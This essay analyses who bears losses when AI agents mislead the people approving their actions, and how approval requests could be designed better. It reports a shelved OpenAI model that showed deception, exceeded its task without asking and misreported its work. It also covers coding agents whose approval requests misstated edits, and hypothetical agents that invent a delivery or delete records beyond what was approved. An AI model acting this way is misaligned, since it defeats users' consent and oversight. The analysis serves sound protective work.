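In September 2026 Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns that researchers raised during internal testing. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within its authorised task and one of reporting what it had done.

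OpenAI found the problem before release, so its tests worked in this case. But the episode is a reason not to assume that each new model will be more honest than the last. The two failings are also worse together, because a user has no chance to refuse when a model exceeds its task without asking, and she may not find out if it then misreports what it did. The risk of the model acting without permission is lower if the app, rather than the model, determines which actions need approval, because the model can't then skip the request.

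### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026 the security company Wiz published research showing that approval requests in six coding agents could misstate the action the user was approving. It had told the vendors early in the year, and they responded in different ways, as Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* reports:

- Amazon, Google and Cursor treated the problem as a vulnerability and issued fixes.
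- Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the report but had not issued a fix by the time Wiz published.
- Anthropic disputed that Claude Code had a vulnerability. It replied that a user who trusts a folder and approves an edit owns that decision, which put the problem "outside our threat model", meaning outside the dangers the product is supposed to guard against.

Anthropic later said that this first reply had been automatic and that it had already shipped a warning.

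The first reply is defensible, because users choose which folders to open and no vendor can inspect every piece of software they might download. *GhostApproval and the Coding-Agent Supply Chain*, from the security newsletter clinesec, calls it "a coherent position" but criticizes how vendors responded. The reply resembles the rule in *Philipp*, under which a customer who is deceived into giving a clear instruction bears the consequences.

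But trusting a folder is a broad decision that users often make with little information. The coding agent Vibe asks users whether they trust a folder when it contains files that can change how the agent behaves. According to its developer, Mistral, the dialog lists the files it detects but does not analyse them. Someone who clicks "Trust folder" has agreed to let the agent work there, but not to every action it might take, and she has even less reason to expect that a later request will describe the action wrongly.

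Her approval of the edit does not fill that gap either. She approved what the request described, and if the agent did something else, the vendor is relying on her agreement to an action she never saw. Barclays could say that someone else had deceived Mrs Philipp. Here an outsider may have set the trap, but the vendor's own product displayed the misleading request. Three vendors fixed the problem, so it was evidently possible to do better. (What the law makes of this is a separate matter.)

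Anthropic's later statement partly answers the criticism, because an automatic reply is weak evidence of what a company believes. The value of the warning depends on whether users act on it. Li and colleagues found that security warnings often made people trust an agent more, and that the useful ones interrupted the user and made the facts easy to check. A month after the dispute, Anthropic reported that testers had approved 86 per cent of visibly dangerous commands. By then it was moving most of these decisions from users to an automated check, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a click makes the user responsible for whatever follows.

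## Existing law when an AI agent misleads the person approving

UK regulators have not said who pays when an AI agent's payment goes wrong. The law firm Freshfields noted this in *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), and Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* reported the same for agents that pay the wrong merchant or misread an instruction. A court deciding the four workshop cases would have to apply payments law, contract law and product liability law, most of which is older than AI agents.

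### Approving to the agent and approving to the bank

The workshop owner says yes in the agent's app, but under the UK 2017 Regulations her consent must take the form she agreed with her bank. The law firm Ashurst points out in *AI Powered Payment Agents* that agreeing with a merchant or another third party may therefore not be enough. Much depends on how the agent reaches her account:

- The agent prepares the payment and she confirms it in her bank's own app. She has clearly consented.
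- The agent's provider is a regulated payment initiation firm, a business that starts payments from accounts held elsewhere. The Regulations let her consent through such a firm.
- The agent logs in with her password. She could argue that she never consented in the agreed form. Her bank would reply that she let the software act for her, and that a customer who deliberately shares her security details can lose her right to a refund. This argument is unsettled.

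In the first two arrangements, the payments in versions A, B and C are authorised, because the bank sent the amount she approved to the account she approved.

If the agent showed her one account number and sent the bank another, the outcome would be different because she never consented to that payment. Article 46 of the EU Regulation bars a payment initiation firm from changing the amount or the payee, and the UK 2017 Regulations contain a similar ban. The bank has to refund her, and can then recover the money from the initiation firm if that firm was responsible. But the ban does not cover the explanation that persuaded her to approve the payment details, so it would not help her in versions A to C.

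If the provider is not a regulated firm, the customer might rely on the new Article 49(1a), which treats a payment as unauthorised when a "third party" changes it without her consent. The agent is unlikely to qualify as a third party because software is not a person. The company that supplies it is a better candidate, since it is separate from both the customer and her bank. The company could argue that the agent was her tool and that she therefore changed the payment herself, but this is hard to accept when the agent departed from what she had approved. She may not need Article 49(1a) anyway, because the payment also fails the ordinary consent test in Article 49.

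She would still need evidence. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. The agent's provider probably has the record of what she approved. Authentication rules reduce the problem where they require the bank to show her the amount and payee for each payment, but some products authenticate her once and then give the agent a digital token for later payments.

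Under Regulation E, an American consumer who lends someone her bank card bears the loss if that person takes more than she allowed, until she tells her bank that the person is no longer authorized. An AI agent's provider seems to be in the same position as the borrower if she gave it her login details. If the agent is only a tool, she made the transfer herself. She bears the loss on either reading, though a court could find that a particular payment fell outside any authority she gave.

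### Version A: the fraudster's account number

In the UK, the owner can probably claim under the reimbursement requirement, because a human fraudster altered the invoice, the money went to his account, and she meant to pay someone else. The scam definition does not require him to deceive her face to face, so it should not matter that his false details reached her through software. If her bank deducts the full excess, she gets £3,900 back and each bank bears £1,950.

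Her bank might try to refuse on the ground that relying on an agent was grossly negligent. Which? (2026) raised this risk with the Financial Conduct Authority and asked for guidance to rule it out. She already has a good answer under the existing rules, because her only duty before paying is to have regard to warnings, and banks cannot add duties of their own. The rules do not settle what happens when a warning went only to the agent. If the bank reported that the name did not match the account, and the agent carried on without telling her, she could not have considered the warning, but the bank could say she was careless to let software receive its warnings.

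Her approval helps her because the definition covers conduct that deceives "a consumer" into paying. If the agent had paid the invoice by itself, within a monthly budget, the fraudster would have deceived only software, not a consumer. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like*, thinks the refund rules will probably need extending to cover manipulated agents.

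In the EU, the owner would normally bear the loss. She knew she was making a payment, so most national authorities would treat it as authorised, and Article 59 will not cover fraudsters who pose as suppliers. She has a better chance of recovering the money if her bank made a mistake in the name check that EU law has required of euro-area banks since October 2025. American law also leaves the loss with her. Business transfers fall under state versions of the Uniform Commercial Code, which generally let a bank treat an order as the customer's if the bank followed an agreed security procedure.

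She could also claim against the agent's provider, if she can show that it was careless. Passing on the details in an invoice is not obviously careless. But she had bought from this merchant for years, so her records probably held his old account number, and a good bookkeeper would have noticed the change and called him. It is unclear whether a court would expect the same of software.

### Version B: the missing cancellation term

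No refund scheme applies to version B, because nobody was dishonest. The merchant can probably keep the deposit. The owner could argue that the cancellation term came too late to bind her if it first appeared on an invoice sent after the two agreed the order, but years of buying on the same terms would weaken that argument. Under English law, her mistake about the terms does not release her unless the merchant knew about it.

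The owner's remaining claim is against the provider. Under the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982, a business that supplies a service in the UK must use reasonable care and skill, and the Consumer Rights Act 2015 gives consumers an equivalent right. In the EU, a business customer would depend mainly on national contract law. A wrong summary would not by itself breach the UK duty. The owner would have to show that a competent service would have mentioned the term, which seems likely when the term decides whether she can get £4,000 back.

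She must also show what difference the omission from the summary made. It lost her £4,000 if she would have refused to pay a non-refundable deposit, but nothing if she would have paid it and cancelled anyway.

Misrepresentation law, which covers false statements that lead people into contracts, fits this case poorly. The Misrepresentation Act 1967 gives damages against the other party to the contract, and here that party, the merchant, said nothing false. To claim against the provider, she would need the rule on negligent misstatement from *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), under which someone who takes responsibility for giving information can owe a duty of care to the person relying on it. An omission is not usually a misstatement, but a summary that sets out the payment terms and leaves out the one that matters can be a misleading half-truth.

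The best-known decision about a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after his grandmother's death when the airline's chatbot told him he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The chatbot also linked to a page that said he could not. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

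That last point helps the owner, who could have opened the invoice but relied on the summary. The rest of the case helps her less. Air Canada's chatbot described the airline's own fares, whereas her agent described another company's terms. The agent's provider will say that it supplied a tool and gave no advice. The decision also does not bind courts in the UK or the EU.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, takes a similar view to the tribunal. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent as they are for an employee, even if another company built it. They must not let it mislead customers through what it says or leaves out, and fines can reach 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. The guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with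 consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). If the merchant's own chatbot had told a consumer that she could cancel, she would have a strong complaint against the merchant.

The guidance is mainly about agents that businesses use to deal with their customers. When Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the UK in November, the CMA (2026) confirmed that consumer law also applies to products of that kind. What consumers are told about the product while using it must be clear and not omit key information. It is arguable whether this rule covers a statement the agent makes about someone else's invoice. The workshop owner could not rely on the rule in any case, because she is buying for her business.

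### Terms that make the user responsible

A provider can try to settle these arguments in advance by stating in its terms that the user is responsible for checking the software's output, or for every action she approves. Under OpenAI's general terms of December 2024, users had to evaluate output for accuracy before using it, with human review where appropriate. The terms limited the company's liability to the fees paid over the past year or $100, whichever was greater. Users in the UK and the EU had separate terms.

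In English law, standard terms that limit a provider's liability to a business customer for carelessness must be reasonable under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. Consumers in the UK and the EU have stronger protection against unfair terms. The closest precedent is probably *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), in which the House of Lords refused to let a surveyor rely on a disclaimer against the buyer of a modest house. The surveyor knew that she would rely on his valuation and was unlikely to pay for a second one. An owner who pays for an agent so that she doesn't have to read every invoice is in a similar position to the buyer.

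The provider also has decent arguments. It may charge £20 a month for software that handles payments of thousands of pounds, and it cannot easily adjust that fee for the risk of each payment. The judges in *Smith* also suggested that disclaimers might be reasonable for commercial property, where buyers can look after themselves. If foreign law governs the contract, the 1977 Act may not protect her at all. A term that makes her responsible for actions she approves is therefore not certain to hold, but it would discourage most people from suing over £4,000.

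### Version C: the delivery that never happened

The UK refund scheme covers a deception only if a dishonest person is behind it, and software is not a person. The provider is a legal person, but a false sentence from its model does not prove that the provider itself was dishonest. Version C also fails another part of the definition, because the owner paid the intended merchant for timber she meant to buy.

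Without a refund, she is one of the insolvent merchant's unsecured creditors, who often recover little. She would be much better off if she had paid by credit card. Under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, the card company shares the seller's liability for misrepresentation or breach of contract on items costing more than £100 and up to £30,000. Sole traders can sometimes use section 75 too.

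Which? thinks AI agents could undermine this protection. Section 75 depends on a link between the customer, the card company and the supplier. If an AI shopping agent stands between the customer and the supplier, the card company may argue that the link is broken, as card companies already do for some PayPal payments. The argument is weak if the agent only fills in the card details on the supplier's website, but much stronger if the agent's provider takes the customer's money and pays the supplier. The customer may not know which of these happened, and she couldn't tell from an approval request that named only the supplier.

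Her claim against the provider is strongest in version C, because the agent's log contradicts what it told her. She may need a court order to get the log. If she would have held back the £4,000 after a truthful request, her loss is easy to calculate.

She would find it much harder to prove deceit, the English tort of fraud, though proving it would defeat most contractual limits on liability. Deceit requires a person who knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a case about cryptocurrency trades that software had made at absurd prices, Singapore's Court of Appeal judged knowledge by what the programmer had in mind when he wrote the program. That test works for a program that follows fixed rules, but here the model composed the sentence itself, so no programmer had any belief about this delivery. A claim in deceit would be more plausible if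 staff sold the agent without a warning, knowing that it often invented deliveries.

### Version D: the deleted records

Payments law does not cover deleted records. The owner's main claim is again that the provider failed to take reasonable care. The strength of that claim, like whether she consented, depends on how precisely the request identified the records. If the request listed every name, the provider can argue that the owner had the chance to spot customers with open orders.

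The EU has just extended product liability law to software through a 2024 directive, which applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Manufacturers cannot use contract terms to avoid liability. The directive also counts the destruction of data as damage for the first time.

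But the directive excludes data used for professional purposes, so it does not cover her customer records. It also excludes purely financial loss, which rules out the £4,000 in versions A, B and C. The directive might help a consumer, such as a father whose agent asks him to approve the deletion of "duplicate photos" and then deletes the only copies. He could claim the cost of restoring them if he showed that the software was less safe than people are entitled to expect. A court could reduce his compensation if he was partly at fault, and the provider would presumably argue that his approval put him at fault.

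The UK still has the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implements the EU's older directive. The Act probably does not cover software supplied on its own, and it excludes damage to business property.

A second EU proposal, the AI liability directive, might have helped the owner more. It would have made fault easier to prove in claims over harm from AI systems, partly by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence. The Commission proposed it in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims based on a provider's carelessness therefore still depend on each country's law. American claims would likewise depend mostly on the contract and state law.

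Version D can also make the owner liable to other people. Accidental destruction of personal data is a data breach under UK and EU law, so she may have to report it, and customers who suffer harm can claim compensation from her. Freshfields explains that primary liability normally falls on the controller, the business that decides how to use the data, but that a supplier acting outside its authority may count as a controller too. If she approved deleting inactive customers' records and the agent deleted active ones, she could use this argument to try to pass some of the liability to the provider.

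### Approval before and after the act

Agency law has a rule about uninformed approval, but it deals with approval given after the act. When an agent acts without authority, the principal can ratify the act, which means accepting it as if she had authorised it from the start. Section 4.06 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, provides that ratification does not bind a principal who was unaware that she lacked knowledge of material facts. English law has a similar rule.

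Suppose the agent paid the fraudster first and then asked the owner to confirm "this morning's payment to your timber merchant". If she confirmed it without knowing that the account was false, she could argue that her confirmation did not bind her. That argument might fail if she knew she lacked some of the facts, because a principal who approves anyway takes the risk. A provider could argue the same about a user who approves a command she cannot understand.

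The rule does not fit the workshop cases as they stand. The owner approved each action before it happened, which authorised it and left nothing to ratify. She is equally ignorant whether she is asked before or after the act, but the rule helps her only if the agent asks afterwards. This difference makes sense for outsiders, because a bank can rely on her approval only if the approval comes before it pays. *Philipp* protects the bank for much the same reason.

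It makes less sense for the provider, whose own product wrote the misleading request. Section 8.06 of the *Restatement* is more relevant here. An agent who wants the principal's consent to something otherwise disloyal, such as dealing with her on his own account, must first disclose the material facts he knows or should know. Without that disclosure, her consent does not protect him, even if she gave it in advance.

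A court could apply the same idea to providers, but this would extend existing law. Section 8.06 covers loyalty, not honest mistakes, and the *Restatement* treats computer programs as tools, not agents. The provider may not owe the person approving the duties of an agent. The argument is strongest where the provider gains from the approval, for example if its AI agent recommends a supplier without disclosing that the supplier pays the provider a commission.

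The legal point is simpler for the coding agents in the July 2026 dispute. If an agent makes a different edit from the one the user approved, its provider cannot rely on her consent and needs another defence, such as its terms or her earlier decision to trust the folder.

### What the UK authorities are reviewing

In its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), which ran from 14 July to October, HM Treasury accepts that the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 predate AI and may not suit payments by agents. It asks in Question 15 how the Regulations should adapt, and whether the provisions on authentication, consent and "liability for unauthorised payment transactions" need updating.

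The last example does not cover the workshop cases, because the payments in versions A, B and C were authorised and new rules on unauthorised payments would not affect them. The reference to consent is more promising, since the government could decide that approval obtained through a misleading request is not consent, or is not consent that the provider can rely on. The government does not appear to have published a response by early December.

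The Financial Conduct Authority commissioned a wider study from Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) describes five roles for people as AI takes on more of the work: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver, like the workshop owner, authorises actions that the AI has prepared. Mills expects early concerns about accuracy to give way to harder ones about consent, accountability and redress. In version B, however, the owner's consent is in doubt because the summary was inaccurate.

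Mills makes seven recommendations, including a review of which activities need the regulator's authorisation. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, he also wants consumers to be able to give agents limited authority, which the consumer could revoke and others could verify. This would help a bank check whether an agent had permission to pay, but it would not show whether the agent had described the payment truthfully.

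If a provider needs authorisation for what its AI agent does, a customer may be able to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service instead of suing. About 26 per cent of people trust general-purpose AI tools for financial advice, and Mills found that few realise the formal routes to compensation will not apply. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expected the regulator to carry out its review within three to six months.

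The regulator published its expectations for agents in November. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the regulator asked payment firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent, and what liabilities they would take on if they did. The regulator also warned technology companies that calling themselves technology companies does not exempt them from authorisation. It wants AI providers to give clear disclaimers about the limits of the financial information their models provide, and to back those disclaimers with safeguards. Disclaimers may make users more careful, but they can also help a provider resist a claim. In *Hedley Byrne*, the bank that gave the careless information escaped liability because it had disclaimed responsibility.

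On 30 November the regulator followed this with examples of good and poor practice and said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers, as O’Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*. The regulator is also planning a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

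### Who bears the loss today

The table shows who bears the loss before any claim against the agent's provider. It applies when the owner paid by bank transfer, the banks made no mistakes, and the merchant in versions B and C was honest.

| Version | UK | EU | United States | What is settled | What is still argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. False account number | The two banks, except for up to £100 | The owner | The owner | The UK refund rules cover invoice fraud by a human | Whether a warning seen only by the agent counts against her; whether the provider should have noticed the new account |
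| B. Omitted cancellation term | The owner | The owner | The owner | No refund scheme applies | Whether the provider was careless, and whether its terms protect it |
| C. False report of delivery | The owner | The owner | The owner | The UK scheme requires a dishonest person | Whether the provider is liable for the false statement; whether section 75 survives if she pays by card through an agent |
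| D. Deleted records | The owner | The owner | The owner | Payments law does not apply, and the EU directive excludes business data | Whether her approval covered the active customers |

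## Designing approval so that it shows what will happen

In most versions of the workshop case, the owner initially bears the loss, and a claim against the agent's provider would be slow and uncertain. She would be better off if the approval request had shown her the problem. Payment regulators have tried several ways to better inform bank customers before they approve a payment, and developers of AI agents could copy some of them.

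### Checking the name on the account

The UK's Confirmation of Payee service makes the name check that Tidal Energy's bank left out. The EU's equivalent, Verification of Payee, works in much the same way, and Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) sets out the steps:

1. The payer starts a transfer, giving the payee's name and account details.
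2. Her bank sends them to the payee's bank.
3. The payee's bank replies that the name matches the account, that it nearly matches, that it does not match, or that it cannot check.
4. The payer sees the reply and decides whether to go ahead. If the name nearly matches, she also sees the correct one.

The check is useful because the answer comes from the payee's bank, which knows who holds the account and is not the one requesting the payment. A fraudster who puts a false name on an invoice cannot change the name in the bank's records.

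Both services are now in wide use. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week* reports that Confirmation of Payee reaches over 99 per cent of the firms that use Faster Payments. By the end of 2025 it was handling more than 2.7 million checks a day, according to *Pay.UK publishes 2025 Annual Report*. The European Payments Council's *2025* (2026) reports that the EU scheme has more than 2,700 participants. Some members of the ERPB, a European forum for banks and their customers, described less satisfactory experiences of the EU scheme's launch than others did, according to the forum's statement *Instant retail payments in euro* (2025).

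The effect on fraud is harder to measure. The number of checks shows only that people use the service, though in *Confirmation of Payee reaches two billion checks* a Pay.UK executive called that total "unequivocal evidence" that it protects customers. The halving of invoice and mandate scams since 2020 is better evidence, because name checks are best suited to stopping those scams. Banks also improved other controls in those years, so name checks probably caused only part of the drop.

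A name check cannot help a payer who already knows whose account she is paying. According to Payment Expert (2026), fraud in 2025 was concentrated in scams where the payer knows this. Mrs Philipp named Lambi Petroleum as the payee herself, so a name check would probably have shown a match.

If an AI agent fills in the payment details, the user may never see the bank's "no match" reply. The app should copy that reply into the approval request without letting the model rewrite it. Developers could likewise copy other important facts from sources the model does not control, such as the customer database or the carrier's delivery records.

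### Limits and waiting periods

Article 51 of the EU Regulation, in the agreed text from the Council of the EU (2026), lets a customer limit how much can leave her account in one payment or over a given period. Her bank cannot change the limit on its own. If she raises it remotely, the increase takes effect only after four hours. She can change the length of this delay or opt out of it, but she must first wait out the current delay.

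Suppose a fraudster calls a customer at 2 pm and persuades her to send him €10,000. Her limit is €2,000, so she raises it, but she cannot send the money until 6 pm. Persuading her to opt out of the wait would not help him, because the opt-out would also take effect at 6 pm. Her bank must notify her as soon as she requests the change and again when the wait ends, which gives her two more chances to reconsider. The same four-hour wait applies when someone activates a banking app remotely, so a thief who sets up a victim's account on his own phone cannot use it immediately.

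A wait helps only if something changes the customer's mind before it ends, and the man who deceived the Philipps kept their trust for weeks. A wait also doesn't protect customers who opted out of it long before the fraudster called. The rule does not apply yet, so nobody has measured its results.

UK banks must normally deliver a payment by the end of the next business day, but since 30 October 2024 the law has let them take up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has deceived the payer. The bank can use the time to contact the payer or the police, and it must normally tell the payer about the delay and the reasons for it. The separate effect of this change is unknown because it began so soon after the refund rules.

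The EU Regulation turns a similar power into a duty. When a bank suspends a payment under Article 65, it must give the payer enough information to understand the risk it has identified. This does not apply to instant transfers, which are the hardest payments to recover and leave the least time for an explanation. For those, the bank decides from what it already knows, and if it refuses the payment, it has ten seconds to notify the payer.

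An AI agent could have the same kind of limits, provided the app enforces them and the model cannot change them. A wait would be most useful when the user gives the agent wider permission. At present, a user who clicks "don't ask again" in a coding agent, perhaps because she is tired of clicking, usually removes the protection at once. If the change took four hours to take effect, she would still have the protection for her current task.

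For deletions, the best equivalent of a hold is a recovery period. The app in version D could have hidden the 1,200 records for 30 days before erasing them. This would have protected the owner even if she had approved the request without reading it, which a better request could not do.

### General and specific warnings

Banks often show warnings before a payment, but research gives them only limited support. A review of research on scam prevention for the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, found that even warnings at the moment of payment often fail, partly because fraudsters stir up emotions that disrupt clear thinking. It recommends warnings that name particular types of scam or the tactics fraudsters use. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud* suggests aiming warnings at riskier payments and telling the customer clearly what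 to do. It also suggests that timing matters, because a customer may have already decided to buy by the payment stage.

*Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* reports an experiment that directly compared specific and less specific warnings. Volunteers telephoned 895 people whom US postal inspectors had identified as fraud victims. Some heard a warning about one type of fraud, some heard about a different type, and the rest answered questions about television. Two or four weeks later, the researchers tried a mock fraud of the first type on all of them. Both warnings reduced the number of people who fell for it. People warned about that type of fraud were more likely to refuse outright than just be sceptical. However, their warning seemed to wear off with time, while the warning about a different type did not.

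A specific warning is stronger at first but not better in every respect. How this applies to a payment screen is still uncertain. In 2025 Gulesci registered a trial, *Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App*, to compare general tips, tips about particular scams and a visual warning just before the customer confirms.

A warning from an AI agent's app would appear with the request, so it matters less if its effect fades over several weeks. The user is also usually inattentive rather than frightened, and no fraudster is on the telephone telling her to ignore the warning. The app's warning can be more specific than any in the experiment, because it can refer to the action itself. "This account number is new, and your last 14 payments to this merchant went to a different one" gives the workshop owner a reason to ring the merchant, while "AI can make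 mistakes, so check important details" applies to every request and doesn't tell her what to check. Li and colleagues likewise found that useful warnings made the facts easy to check.

### Signed records of what the user approved

Technology and card companies are working on a different problem, how to prove afterwards what the user agreed to. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since handed its development to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure logins. AP2 began with card payments, and its developers plan to add bank transfers.

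Suppose the workshop owner asks her agent to buy a £199 sander. In the version that AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes, the purchase goes like this:

1. The agent finds a sander and fills a basket at an online shop.
2. The shop sends back a digitally signed record of the item and the price. If anybody alters the record, the signature no longer fits.
3. The agent drafts two documents, called mandates. The checkout mandate covers what she is buying and goes to the shop. The payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card, and goes to the firms that handle the payment. A code calculated from the shop's record ties both to this basket.
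4. A "Trusted Surface" shows her the content of the mandates. This is a screen that runs on ordinary code, with no AI model involved. It could be her bank's app or a separate part of the agent's own app.
5. She approves with her fingerprint. The Trusted Surface signs the mandates and returns them to the agent.
6. The agent sends the payment mandate to her digital wallet, which checks it and issues a token for this purchase only.
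7. The agent gives the token and the checkout mandate to the shop. The shop compares the mandate with the basket, and its payment processor checks the payment mandate.
8. The shop and the processor issue signed receipts.

She can also approve the purchase in advance. She might sign a mandate for one sander, either of two models, from a named shop, for no more than £200. The agent then signs the final order, and the shop and the payment firms check that it meets her conditions. If the shop is unsure, it can require her to approve the final basket herself. The developers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a possible attacker. Someone who manipulates this agent might make it choose the worse sander, but could not make it spend £2,000.

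The card networks' schemes cover other parts of the problem. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol adds a signature to an agent's web requests so that a shop can identify the agent. The payments company Eco notes in *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* that AP2 does not do this, so the two protocols can work together. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the customer's card number with a token that only a particular agent can use.

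A valid signature is good evidence that someone who passed the authentication check approved these terms and that nobody has changed them since. If the agent ordered a £400 sander instead, the mandate would show that she had not agreed to buy it. Banks often lack this evidence today.

But a signature cannot show that what the agent told her was true. A mandate has no field for the reasons behind a purchase. In version C, the owner would have read in the agent's message that the timber had arrived, then signed a mandate with the right merchant and amount. Every detail in the record would be correct, so she would look well informed. A signed mandate should not be taken as proof that she understood what she was approving, just as a bank's authentication record does not prove that the customer authorised a payment. Developers could make the record fairer by including the agent's explanation in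 what she signs. If the explanation turned out to be false, she would have evidence against the provider.

In one AP2 example, the agent's request contains the text for the confirmation screen and, separately, the terms for the user to sign. The Trusted Surface is responsible for showing her the terms. It can do this reliably only if it builds the screen from those terms, or at least checks that the agent's text matches them. Otherwise she could sign terms that differ from what she read, which is close to what happened in the coding agents that Wiz tested.

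### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, override it and stop it.

Article 14 requires more than an approval button, because a person who sees only a misleading summary cannot interpret the output correctly. But it sets no measurable standard. For example, a provider does not have to show that overseers catch a certain share of planted errors, the kind of evidence Ben Green wanted before anyone relied on human oversight.

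The rule also covers few of the agents that people use to pay bills or manage files. High-risk uses include recruitment and decisions about credit, so the rule would normally cover an agent that ranks job applicants but would not cover the workshop owner's agent. Even for the listed uses, the rule has not started to apply. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* describes an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, days before the original start date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for these uses.

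### What each tool would have caught

The table shows how the tools apply to the workshop cases. The last row extends the idea behind the name check to other facts, which the app itself would look up and show to the owner.

| Tool | A. False account number | B. Omitted cancellation term | C. False report of delivery | D. Deleted records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name check | Probably, if the reply reached her | No | No | No |
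| Limit, wait or hold | Only if £4,000 was over her limit or her bank suspected fraud | Only if it gave her a reason to read the invoice | Only if she used the time to look for the timber | A recovery period would have saved the records |
| Signed mandate | Only if the merchant had signed his account details | Only if the signed terms included the cancellation rule and the screen showed it | No | No |
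| Facts the app looks up | Yes, by comparing the account with earlier payments | Yes, by quoting the term from the invoice | Yes, by searching the log for a delivery note | Yes, by counting open orders |

Looking up the facts would have caught all four problems, but it is the hardest approach to build. Someone has to decide in advance which facts matter. Ordinary code can then easily compare account numbers and count open orders. Version B is harder, because cancellation terms are worded in many ways. The app might need a second AI model to find the term, and that model could miss it too. The app should at least quote the invoice word for word, so that the owner does not have to rely on another summary.

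The signed mandate offers some protection in version A, because a fraudster who has broken into the merchant's email can change an invoice but cannot sign it as the merchant without the merchant's signing key. For this to work, small suppliers would have to start signing their invoices, and the app would have to treat unsigned ones as suspicious.

### Fewer requests with better information

Adding a warning to every request could leave the user less protected if frequent interruptions make her stop reading, as the results from Anthropic's testers suggest.

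The name check avoids most of this inconvenience because it runs on every payment but interrupts the payer only when something is wrong. The four-hour wait also causes little trouble, because customers rarely raise their limits. Both measures inconvenience customers only in unusual cases.

An agent's app could work in a similar way. Suppose the workshop owner receives 50 payment requests a week, of which 45 are for less than £500 and go to accounts she has paid before. The app could let those 45 through and list them for her each evening. She would then have five decisions a week, and the app could show the relevant facts with each one. The £4,000 payment in version A would be one of the five, because it was over £500 and the account was new.

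However, she no longer sees the 45 small payments before they go out. Errors in them could cost up to £22,500 in a week, so she would also need a weekly limit. Fraudsters would adapt too, as those in the UK reportedly did by switching to smaller payments. They could easily evade a limit on payment size alone, but a rule that sends every new account to the owner for approval would still catch a fraudster who used a new account.

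Fixed rules should determine what the user is shown, based on factors such as the action's size, whether the payee is new and whether the user can undo it. If the model decides which actions are important enough to mention, an error could mean the user is never asked. Rules can be wrong too, but the user can read them beforehand and change them.

Payments law in the EU will also discourage extra requests. Under Article 44 of the EU Regulation, a bank may not require two rounds of strong authentication when a payment initiation firm has already sent it all the details of a payment. It also may not insist on checking the permission the customer gave that firm. The legislators want to stop banks from obstructing competitors that start payments from their customers' accounts. When an agent pays through such a firm, the bank generally won't be able to make up for a poor approval request by adding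 a second one, so the first has to contain what the customer needs to know.

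## Proposals for dividing losses caused by AI agents

A company has little reason to build an app that looks up the facts for the user if it never pays for losses caused by misleading approval requests. Most proposals for dividing these losses would give the company a reason to do so, but they differ on how much it should pay, whether it must have done something wrong, and how much of the loss should stay with the person who approved the action. The company might be the provider, which supplies the agent, or the developer, which built the AI model inside it. Often one company is both.

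### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi set out the best-known principle for dividing losses in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He wanted the law to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them, for example by placing a loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply, even if that person did nothing wrong.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on a similar principle from the economist Steven Shavell and warns that when several parties could each reduce a loss, any party that would bear none of it will invest too little in prevention. Current law often causes this underinvestment with AI agents, because it can hold the person who approves the last step liable but not the company that designed the faulty part.

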